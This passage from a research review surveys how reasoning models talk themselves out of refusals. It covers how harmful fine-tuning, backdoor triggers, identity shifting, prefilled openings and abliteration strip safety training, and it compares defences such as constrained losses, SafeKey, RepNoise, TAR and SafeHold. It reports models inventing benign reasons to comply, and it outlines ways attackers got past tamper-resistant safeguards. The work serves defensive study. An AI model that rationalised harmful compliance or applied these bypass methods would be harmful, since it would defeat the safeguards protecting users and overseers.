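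Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, used almost the same name for a narrower event, in which at least one sentence of the thinking gives a reason not to refuse. They studied models that developers had trained further on mathematics, science or code without trying to weaken safety. Attack success rates on plain harmful requests were below 5% before this training and between 60% and 95% after it. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed such a sentence. For example, a model asked how to steal customers' card details supposed that the user might be a security professional. The rates after training are high partly because the threshold was strict, with any answer scoring at least 2 out of 5 counted as harmful.

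In more than 85% of the cases with such a sentence, the thinking had also stated that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. That test contained only harmful requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The result still rules out the possibility that the models had lost the ability to recognize harm.

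Yong and Bach then examined internal signals in one 7-billion-parameter model. When its reasoning included sentences such as "Maybe the user is just curious", the signal of harm was weaker and the signal of compliance was stronger. Restoring the harm signal after such a sentence brought refusals back.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, describe a more sudden change. They trained a probe on the model's hidden states to predict refusal. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high throughout the thinking and dropped at the last few tokens before the answer. The refusals used to train the probe all came from harmful requests and the normal answers from ordinary conversations, so the probe may partly have detected a harmful topic instead of an intention to refuse. But they also found that disabling about 3% of the model's attention heads,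 the parts that carry information between tokens, brought attack success below 10%, so the capacity to refuse was still there and something was suppressing it. *HarmThoughts* (2026), which labels reasoning sentence by sentence, finds that some models override their safety gradually and others abruptly.

These findings match earlier evidence from models without a chain of thought, which also still recognized harm after they stopped refusing. The findings also explain why small fixes can work. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training, and it then refused more than 95% of harmful requests.

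### Training the step from recognition to refusal

In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the point in the thinking where this link should form. Distilled models usually begin by restating the request. The next sentence, which the researchers call the key sentence, tends to indicate whether the answer will be safe. "Hmm, this is concerning" usually leads to a safe answer, while starting on the task usually leads to a harmful one.

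The restatement often contains enough information to judge the request. The researchers took 148 restatements from successful attacks on a safety-trained model and showed them to the same model without the original prompts. It labelled 80.4% of them unsafe, although it had complied with all the requests.

SafeKey adds two loss terms to ordinary training on safety reasoning. The first trains small classifiers to predict, from the model's hidden states before the key sentence, whether the request is safe, which strengthens that signal inside the model. The second hides the request and trains the model to write the key sentence using only its own restatement of the request. When the researchers prefilled the first 20 tokens of a harmful response, the 8B model responded harmfully 70.2% of the time without safety training, 24.0% with ordinary safety training and 12.4% with SafeKey. The model trained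 with SafeKey also refused more harmless requests.

Mao and colleagues instead edit the faulty reasoning. One version keeps the model's original thinking, adds a self-check after it, and trains only on the self-check and the answer. In the other version, the model rewrites the faulty steps, so the training data don't contain them. On Qwen3-32B, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 35.2% to 8.8% with the self-check and to 3.2% with the rewriting. On Qwen3-8B, the two versions did about equally well. Training a model to recover from faulty reasoning is therefore not always the best protection against disguised prompts. These tests did not include prefilled reasoning, where a model trained without faulty steps might do worse.

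### Does longer thinking give more chances to recover?

Longer thinking gives a model more chances to correct a bad start, but also more chances to justify complying. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the effect of length by forcing open-weight models to think for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. Refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed, with Qwen3-8B refusing about 70% at every length. When the researchers judged the thinking instead of the answer, safety fell by 20% to 40% as the thinking grew longer.

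An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that at each step, harmless thinking has a 1% chance of turning harmful, and harmful thinking has a 4% chance of turning back. As the chain grows, the chance that the thinking is harmful at a given step settles at 20% (1 / (1 + 4)), so lengthening an already long chain makes no difference to the answer. But the share of chains that have been harmful at some point keeps rising, reaching 63% after 100 steps. If training raised the chance of turning back to 19%, only 5% of long chains would end in a harmful state, but 63% would still have been harmful at some point in the first 100 steps.

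Other evidence suggests that longer thinking can do harm. When Yin and colleagues cut the thinking short in models that showed the sudden drop, refusals increased. Wu and colleagues saw no such effect across a wider set of models, but they ended the thinking with the words "Final Answer:", which may itself discourage refusal.

The content of a model's thinking seems to matter more than its length. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes a system that monitors the thinking of models that take both images and text, and inserts "Wait, think safely" when a safety score drops too low. Attack success on one model fell from 63.3% to 5.7%. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. The models could recover once prompted, but they often failed to begin recovering without training or outside help.

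### A safe answer after harmful thinking

A reasoning model's thinking can contain harmful content even when its final answer is safe. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), Qwen3-8B refuses a request about evading a drug test, but its thinking sets out detailed ways to do it. In an example from *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), the thinking recommends confronting a neighbour in a secluded place because there would be fewer witnesses, but the answer advises against a physical confrontation.

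Recovery scores depend on whether the judge reads the thinking or only the final answer. SafeKey's results cover the whole response, including the thinking. RECAP's training reward and tests cover only the final answer, so a model can score 98% and still write a good deal of harmful text in its thinking. Self-ReSET also rewards only the answer. *Beyond Safe Answers* trains on the thinking as well and shows examples in which the thinking turns towards refusal sooner, though it also includes a case where some concern remains.

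How much this matters depends on who can read the thinking. Anyone running an open-weight model can read all of it, but a company can hide its model's thinking. Accounts from 2025 differ on how often companies did. Wu and colleagues describe hidden reasoning as common practice at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while *ReasoningShield* (2025) lists Google's and Anthropic's models among those that showed it in full. *ReasoningShield* also found that existing moderation tools, which were built to check answers, do poorly at detecting harm in reasoning.

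Hiding a model's reasoning does not remove every risk. Wu and colleagues point out that some models call outside tools while they think, so a harmful step can take effect before the model writes an answer. Attackers can also sometimes use carefully designed prompts to get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning.

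## Can fine-tuning be constrained so that refusals survive it?

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can preserve most of a small model's refusals, even when a customer submits only harmful examples. Qi and colleagues did this in 2024 with a loss that limits how much training can raise each token's probability, with the strictest limits near the start of the answer. The same loss worked well in one later set of tests and poorly in another. There is also evidence that a fine-tuned model can begin to refuse and then comply anyway, so some newer methods protect more than the start of the answer.

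### Six steps to an unsafe model

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Those six steps amount to only three or four passes through the data.

The aligned model gave the first tokens of each harmful answer very low probabilities, so the loss and its gradient were largest there. Fine-tuning also changed the model's predictions most at those positions, as measured by KL divergence from the aligned model. Predictions for later tokens needed to change less because the aligned model already tended to continue a harmful answer once it had begun.

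Fine-tuning on harmless data also affected the opening of the response most. Within ten steps, ASR reached 13.6% when the researchers fine-tuned the same model to write database queries and 22.1% when they trained it to summarise conversations. Both figures are close to the ASR after more than 600 steps. The researchers suggest that this is because the chat model usually opens ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training answers start directly with the query or summary. Training then makes large changes at the positions where refusals also begin, and may accidentally weaken them.

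### A loss that slows large changes

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −log p_new(yₜ) for each token yₜ of the training answer, where p_new is the probability from the model in training. The constrained fine-tuning loss also uses the aligned model's probability for the same token, p_aligned. For each position t, let

Δₜ = log p_aligned(yₜ) − log p_new(yₜ)

The loss is then

L = Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log(1 + exp(βₜΔₜ))

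The constant βₜ sets how tight the constraint is at position t. As βₜ approaches zero, the term for that position becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p_new(yₜ), plus a constant. As βₜ grows large, the term approaches 2·max(Δₜ, 0), which is zero once the new model gives the token at least as much probability as the aligned model did. Raising one token's probability means lowering another's, so if every token can occur in the data at that position, this second form of the loss is zero only if the new model matches the aligned one exactly.

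The gradient shows what happens between these limits. It equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ(log p_aligned(yₜ) − log p_new(yₜ)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start of training the two models are identical, so the weight is 1. It falls as the token becomes more likely:

| Rise in log-probability | Probability multiplied by | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 2 |
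|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.005 |

The loss depends on ratios of probabilities, which helps separate harmful changes from harmless ones. If the aligned model gives a compliant opening word a probability of one in a million, the word's log-probability must rise by about 13 before it appears half the time. A word that already has a 20% chance needs a rise of only 1.6 to become certain. The constraint therefore restrains an improbable harmful opening much more than a small change of wording, and nobody has to label the examples. But the weight never reaches zero, so the loss slows a token's rise without preventing it.

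Qi and colleagues also derive the loss from reinforcement learning. They treat each token in the customer's data as better than what the aligned model would have written, and add a KL penalty of strength βₜ for moving away from that model. The derivation resembles DPO's, but it works token by token and doesn't need rejected answers.

### What the constraint saved

The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens 2 to 5 and 0.1 for the rest. They tested three fine-tuning attacks. The first used the 100 harmful examples. The second, identity shifting, used 100 examples that taught the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent and open every answer with an affirmative phrase. The third, a backdoor attack, mixed 100 refusals with 100 harmful answers to requests that contained a trigger phrase, so that the model would look safe to anyone who did not know the phrase.

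The experiments also included fine-tuning on three harmless datasets: Samsum for summarising conversations, SQL Create Context for database queries, and GSM8k for school mathematics. Before any fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was below 2% for both models.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary loss | Llama-2-7B-Chat, constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary loss | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, constrained |
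|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GSM8k | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The models still learned most of the harmless tasks. The scores below measure word overlap with a reference answer (ROUGE-1) for Samsum and SQL, and accuracy for GSM8k:

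| Task | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, ordinary loss | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, before | Gemma, ordinary loss | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| SQL Create Context | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| GSM8k | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

The largest cost was in mathematics on Llama-2, where the constraint removed about a quarter of what the model would otherwise have gained.

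### Why the settings matter

To test whether the extra protection at the opening was necessary, Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2 with the same β at every position:

| β setting | Harmful examples, ASR | Identity shifting, ASR | Backdoor, ASR | Samsum score | SQL score | GSM8k accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 51.7 | 99.1 | 39.4% |
| 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 17.1% | 24.3% | 49.8 | 98.6 | 34.8% |
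| 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 42.5 | 92.6 | 2.1% |
| Tighter for the first five tokens | 4.6% | 8.1% | 10.9% | 50.1 | 98.5 | 37.4% |

With β set to 2 for every token, the model was very safe, but its mathematics score fell from 25.5% before training to 2.1% after. It learned the tasks when β was 0.1 throughout, but lost most of its refusals under attack. Concentrating the constraint on five tokens balanced safety and task performance better than any uniform value tested.

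The weight is 1 at the beginning, so the first steps are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning and can break the refusals before the constraint takes effect. The researchers therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, which is called warm-up. With warm-up, the ASR after training on harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 29.1% without it. For identity shifting, the ASR was 8.1% with warm-up and 69.6% without. Warm-up hardly changed the backdoor result.

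Warm-up alone did not protect against harmful examples, and the attack success rate (ASR) after ordinary fine-tuning still reached 89.4%. On harmless data, however, warm-up accounted for nearly all of the protection. With warm-up and the ordinary loss, ASR was 3.8% after Samsum and 3.3% after SQL, compared with 3.2% for both with the constraint added. The main results show large gains on harmless data because they compare constrained training with warm-up to ordinary training without it. A provider worried only about accidental damage might get most of the benefit from warm-up alone, without losing task performance. These results also fit the explanation that harmless data weaken safety through large early training steps.

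### Who can impose the loss

This loss function, like any other, protects a model only when the provider runs the fine-tuning, so it cannot protect open weights that someone has downloaded. Qi and colleagues suggest it as an extra layer of protection for fine-tuning services such as OpenAI's. The loss adds little computation because the aligned model's probability for each training token stays fixed, so the provider can calculate it once. The provider can also apply the loss to a model that has already had recovery training.

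### Tightening the constraint on risky data

A fixed β treats a cooking recipe and a recipe for a weapon alike. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, instead adjust the constraint to the estimated risk of each batch of training data. Their loss is

L = (1 − w) · L_task + w · L_KL, with w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) · s

L_task is the ordinary loss, L_KL is the divergence from the aligned model over the answer, and s is a risk score from 0 to 1. If w_min were 0.1 and w_max 0.9, the task loss would get 90% of the weight on a batch with no apparent risk and 10% on one that looked certain to be harmful. The weights do not depend on a token's position in the answer.

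Either a linear probe or a second language model, gpt-oss-20b, provides s. The probe predicts harm from the aligned model's hidden states after that model has processed the request but before it writes anything. gpt-oss-20b scores answers from both the aligned model and the model in training. The probe needs much less compute, but gpt-oss-20b can detect harm that depends on the wording of the answer.

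Goel and colleagues compared this method with the 2024 loss on five newer models. For the main attack, they trained the models for 20 passes on 300 harmful examples from HEx-PHI. With ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the attack success rate above 96%.

| Model | Harmful data, 2024 loss | Harmful data, adaptive loss | Backdoor trigger, 2024 loss | Backdoor trigger, adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
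| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.3% | 1.7% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 3.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.7% | 5.7% | 46.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.0% | 9.1% | 44.3% | 18.0% |

The 2024 loss worked well against plain harmful data but much less well against backdoors, where the adaptive method made a large difference on every model except Phi. Phi's ASR with the trigger was only 10% after ordinary fine-tuning, so there was little to defend against. Identity shifting was a weak test here, since it raised ASR to at most 23% with no defence. Small differences between the methods mean little, because Qwen2.5-7B's ASR before any fine-tuning ranged from 3% to 17% across the experiments.

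An adaptive constraint also depends on its risk score. Harmless-looking data that weaken refusals would get a low score and therefore a loose constraint.

### Choosing which tokens to hold

Another way to make the constraint more selective is to apply it to particular words instead of positions or examples. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for words that safety training had made more likely. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuse harmful requests, compared its token probabilities with the base model's at each position, and kept the 50 tokens with the largest average increase. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

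Raising the scores of these tokens at every step in the base model reduced ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%. This is unsurprising, since constantly favouring words like "cannot" will produce refusals, and the test used only harmful requests. Blocking all 50 tokens raised ASR only to 41.5%, which suggests the model had other ways to avoid a harmful answer.

Their method, PACT, adds a KL penalty that keeps the probabilities of these 50 tokens near the aligned model's throughout the answer and leaves other tokens mostly free. But if the aligned model's alignment is shallow, it gives refusal words little probability once it has processed the start of a harmful answer, so matching it preserves very little. PACT therefore runs the aligned model a second time on only the answer so far, without the request, and blends the two sets of scores. It gives more weight to the scores from the second run when the model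 being trained seems less confident about how to refuse.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 training examples, of which 10% were harmful. On HarmBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the ASRs were:

| Model and task | Ordinary loss | 2024 loss | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8k | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 95.0% | 45.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |
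| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8k | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8k | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8k | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

The 2024 loss also stopped Qwen2.5-7B from learning mathematics. Its accuracy was 56.6% before training and 56.0% after, compared with 81.7% with the ordinary loss and 80.9% with PACT. Llama-3.2-1B improved only from 42.8% to 43.7%, compared with 46.4% with the ordinary loss. The 2024 loss did not reduce the gains of Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B in this way.

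These results conflict with those of Goel and colleagues. In their HarmBench tests, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.05 after training with the 2024 loss, compared with 0.86 after ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 78.5% with the same loss on a model of the same name. Training length may partly explain the difference. The main 2024 attacks ran for about 50 steps with large batches, while Wang and colleagues trained for about 7,500 steps with batches of two. Since the weight in the loss never reaches zero, thousands of small steps could add up to a large change. Neither paper tests this explanation, and both groups compared the older loss with their own method.

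Most of PACT's gain came from a better guide for what to preserve, rather than from the choice of tokens that its title emphasizes. On the news task, ASR was 73.0% with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary and 69.0% when the penalty was restricted to the 50 tokens. Giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%, still slightly worse than the 45.5% of the 2024 loss. Adding a version of the aligned model that was not given the request as a guide lowered ASR to 10.5%.

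### Refusals that begin and then give way

Fine-tuning attacks that do not depend on changing the opening tokens have got past defences of this kind. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, provide related evidence from models that write code. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful examples about cyberattacks, they gave it 110 harmful requests and recorded how likely it was to open with a refusal:

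| Probability of a refusal at the start | Requests | Answers that began to refuse and then turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

In the 2024 diagnosis, starting with a refusal phrase nearly always kept even an untrained base model safe, but here it failed in three quarters of cases. Fine-tuning can evidently weaken the continuation of a refusal as well as its opening, although this result comes from one model and one dataset. In the main experiments, harmful examples on general topics damaged the opening itself, reducing the probability of a refusal opening to between 3% and 7% across five models.

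Those general examples also did more damage to code safety than harmful examples about code. A provider therefore cannot tell from the subject of a customer's data which refusals are at risk. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) addresses this by matching the aligned model's full output distribution on a separate set of safety data. Tian and colleagues likewise keep their safety data separate from the customer's. Their defence, SafeHold, uses eight harmful requests and one fixed two-sentence refusal, and its loss has three parts:

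L = L_customer + 0.6 · L_anchor + 1.0 · L_path

L_customer is the ordinary loss on the submitted data. L_anchor is the KL divergence between the new model and the aligned model at the first token of the answer to each of the eight requests. L_path trains the model to write the whole refusal.

They trained five models on 300 harmful examples, with every submitted example harmful, and tested them on three sets of malicious coding requests. The average ASRs show how much the rest of the refusal matters:

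| Added safety objective | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| Anchor at the first token | 71.9% |
| Anchor, plus training on the first word of the refusal | 61.7% |
| Training on the whole refusal, no anchor | 43.3% |
| Anchor, plus training on the whole refusal (SafeHold) | 23.1% |

The best of five rival defences averaged 47.4%. SafeHold also did better than the original models, which complied with 52.0% of these requests before any fine-tuning, so part of its effect comes from new safety training. Every update pairs one example from the customer with all eight refusals, so the model trains on refusals far more often than on the customer's data. This may explain why the attack success rate fell from 36.3% after one pass through the harmful data to 23.1% after two.

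SafeHold did not reduce coding ability. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, models defended with SafeHold solved 48.4%, compared with 42.0% before fine-tuning and 38.2% after fine-tuning with no defence. The defended models refused 2.7% of harmless requests, while the undefended models refused 59.0% of them and complied with nearly every harmful one. That is a strange result after training on compliant answers, and it makes the comparison hard to interpret. Since all the submitted data were harmful, the tests also don't measure how well a legitimate customer's model would learn its task.

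The method is sensitive to its settings. With the anchor alone, raising its weight from 0.6 to 1.5 lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) against Llama-3.1-8B from 76.7% to 47.2%, but raising the weight to 3.0 increased the ASR to 92.4%. Doubling the weight on the refusal in the full method also made all five models less safe on average. These comparisons used a single random seed, so chance may explain some of the differences.

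SafeHold's refusals all begin at the first token, as in ordinary safety training. The model learns to finish a refusal it has started but gets no practice in turning back from a harmful opening. Tian and colleagues did not test the model with prefilled answers.

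## Does resisting a prefilled answer also mean resisting fine-tuning?

A model that resists prefilled answers has only limited protection against fine-tuning. Recovery training nearly stopped prefill attacks on Llama-2, but after fine-tuning on harmful examples the model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. The same training preserved refusals much better when the fine-tuning data were harmless. Other researchers have trained models specifically to withstand harmful fine-tuning, but those defences also failed in later tests.

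### Unusual text and changed weights

A prefill puts the model in an unusual context without changing its weights, so the outcome depends on how likely the model is to refuse after a harmful beginning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the outcome depends on how much training it takes to remove the refusals. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) define resistance to fine-tuning as the smallest number of training steps that pushes a model's harmfulness past a chosen threshold.

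An invented example shows how a model could resist prefilled answers without resisting fine-tuning, or the reverse. Suppose a model refuses whenever a certain score is above zero. An ordinary aligned model scores 5 at the first token and −3 after a harmful prefix, and recovery training raises the second score to 4. If each step of harmful fine-tuning lowers both scores by 2, both models lose their opening refusal at the third step, so recovery training has solved the prefill problem without making that refusal last longer. A different kind of training might slow the fall to 0.1 per step. That model would keep its opening refusal for about 50 steps, but it would comply with a harmful prefill from the start because its score after the prefix would still be −3.

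There are also reasons to expect some correlation between resisting prefills and resisting fine-tuning. An attacker who fine-tunes a shallowly aligned model mainly has to change how its responses open, but with a recovery-trained model the attacker has to overcome later refusals as well. The two weaknesses may share a cause too. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" and leaves the model's underlying capabilities in place. If a model can still write the harmful answer, a prefill or a few training steps may bring it out. Removing the capability should help against both attacks.

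### Fine-tuning a model that has learned to recover

Qi and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning attacks on the Llama-2-7B-Chat model they had trained with recovery examples. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning, with and without warm-up. For the backdoor attack, the rate is for tests with the trigger phrase present.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss: original model | Ordinary loss: recovery-trained | Ordinary loss with warm-up: original | Ordinary loss with warm-up: recovery-trained | Constrained loss with warm-up: original | Constrained loss with warm-up: recovery-trained |
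|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Backdoor | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.6% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8k | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

Recovery training removed about a third of the damage from harmful examples and identity shifting, but hardly any from the backdoor. With warm-up, the backdoor worked slightly better on the recovery-trained model than on the original. This may be because the backdoor data also contain refusals to requests without the trigger, so the model can keep its usual refusals, both early and late in a response, and learn a single exception.

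When the model was fine-tuned on harmless data, recovery training removed most of the damage to safety, and the model learned the new tasks about as well as the original did. Harmless data contain no harmful answers, so they don't directly train the model to continue after a harmful beginning, whereas harmful examples train this at every position.

When the fine-tuning data is harmless, warm-up alone gives most of the same benefit, but only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses it. Recovery training also protects people who download a model and fine-tune it carelessly, because the protection is already in the weights.

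Adding recovery training to the constrained loss did not consistently lower the attack success rate (ASR). With warm-up, it lowered ASR after identity shifting but raised it slightly for the other two attacks. Without warm-up, it helped more, cutting ASR from 29.1% to 9.4% for harmful examples and from 69.6% to 28.8% for identity shifting. Warm-up and recovery training both seem to protect the model during the same early steps, before the constraint takes hold.

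The experiment covers only one old model. Every attack ran for a fixed length, so the results do not show how many more steps an attacker would need after recovery training. The experiment also lacks a comparison model with the same amount of extra training on ordinary refusals. Rosati and colleagues provide indirect evidence that more refusals alone would not have helped. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse 10,000 more unsafe questions, and harmful fine-tuning then damaged it at least as much as it damaged the original model in nearly every setting.

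### Making harmful text hard to relearn

Representation noising, or RepNoise, tries to remove the information that a model would need to relearn harmful behaviour. Rosati and colleagues apply it before releasing the weights, with the loss

L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

L_harmless is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, and minimizing it preserves the model's general ability. L_harmful is the same loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training makes those answers less likely. L_noise measures how far the model's hidden states on harmful text are from random noise. If those states were noise, they would contain no information about the text, and later layers could not use them to predict a harmful answer.

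The noise term matters because a model can assign low probability to harmful answers while its hidden states still contain everything needed to produce them. When the researchers trained without that term, the protection held only against the weakest attack. Representation rerouting also changes hidden states, but it only turns them away from their original direction, and further training might reverse that.

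The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates and used a classifier to score the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. Without a defence, the average score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, it stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. They claim this protection only against attacks that use data from the same distribution as the harmful text used in the defence.

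### Practising against the attack

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, makes the fine-tuning attack part of training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeat these steps:

1. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy is, and find the change in weights that would make it safer.
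3. Apply that change to the original model, together with a second loss that preserves its ordinary behaviour.

If θ stands for the weights, the method minimises

λ₁ · E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

The first term scores the model after an attack, so training favours weights that an attacker will have trouble making harmful. Calculating the term's exact gradient would mean working back through all 64 steps of the attack. The researchers instead treat the attack's change to the weights as a constant, so they can apply the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original.

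They built two versions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the main one, they tried to remove expert knowledge relevant to weapons, which they measured with multiple-choice questions. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, accuracy on biosecurity questions averaged 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing.

The other version of TAR protects refusals, and its gain was much smaller. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average ASR was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary model. A model with representation rerouting reached 84.8%, although rerouting had stopped nearly all prefill attacks on the same base model. This is the clearest case of a method that resists prefill attacks well but fine-tuning badly. Bias is an unlikely explanation, since Zou and Phan helped develop both methods.

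### What happened when others repeated the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the original attacks on the published RepNoise and TAR models. They shuffled the attack data, which the RepNoise code had presented in a fixed order, and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one. When they replaced the original training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, the attack succeeded more consistently.

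They tested only the knowledge-removal version of TAR. The original paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third recovered about 45% accuracy on the biosecurity questions. When they ran each attack five times, the best run of each recovered more than 60%. An attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result, so an average or a single run overstates the protection.

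The team also found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the defended model produced extremely large gradients at the start of fine-tuning, and the resulting updates probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. The attacker could avoid this by warming up the learning rate over 100 steps instead of 30 and then gradually lowering it. This helped because TAR depended partly on the first steps going wrong. Tamirisa and colleagues had already seen a related problem while developing TAR, when one loss disrupted only the attacker's first few steps, and they had switched to another loss to prevent it.

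One of the failures required no fine-tuning. An early TAR model answered the biosecurity questions at about chance level in the standard format. When Qi, Wei and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's chat format and extracted the answers from its replies, accuracy rose above 45%. The model still had knowledge that a change in the prompt could reveal, because TAR was designed to defend against changes to the weights. A later version fixed this, but it often gave nonsensical answers to basic biology questions. Both versions also complied with general harmful requests more often than the original model did, at 29.9% and 18.8% on HEx-PHI compared with 4.3%.

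*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also finds that RepNoise's results depend heavily on the random seed. After 20 passes of harmful fine-tuning, its harmfulness score was 15.7 with one seed, 44.4 with another and 36.9 with a third. The paper's own method, BECON, scored between 24.6 and 27.5. If only the first seed had been tested, RepNoise would have looked like the better defence.

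### A broader search for successful attacks

A defence can also look strong because nobody has tuned the attack to it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried 40 settings of each of nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. It kept the setting that produced the most harmful answers while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. This limit matters because a model ruined by an attack may comply but give answers of little use. The paper rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

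Every model had at least one attack that raised its score above 0.74. Five of the models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including ones with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, the triplet loss and TAR. The triplet loss had done better than circuit breakers against attacks on the model's inputs, but it gave no protection against malicious tampering, where the average score was 0.85 with or without it. It did help when the model was fine-tuned on harmless data, with a score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Recovery training showed the same pattern, reducing accidental damage much more than deliberate damage.

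TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model's accuracy on the knowledge test was 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR themselves, it reduced the average score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on two other models.

Defences did better against a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Booster, another method that trains against simulated attacks, lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned its settings. Such a defence could still be useful when a little harmful data gets into an otherwise ordinary dataset, but it would not stop someone who has the weights and time to try several fine-tuning settings.

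### Testing both on the same models

Few studies measure prefilling and fine-tuning together. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning that improves the model at harmful tasks should then make it worse at everything else.

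The researchers prefilled "Sure, here are some ideas. First, ..." for every request. They also tried abliteration, which permanently removes a refusal direction from the weights without any training. The ASRs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
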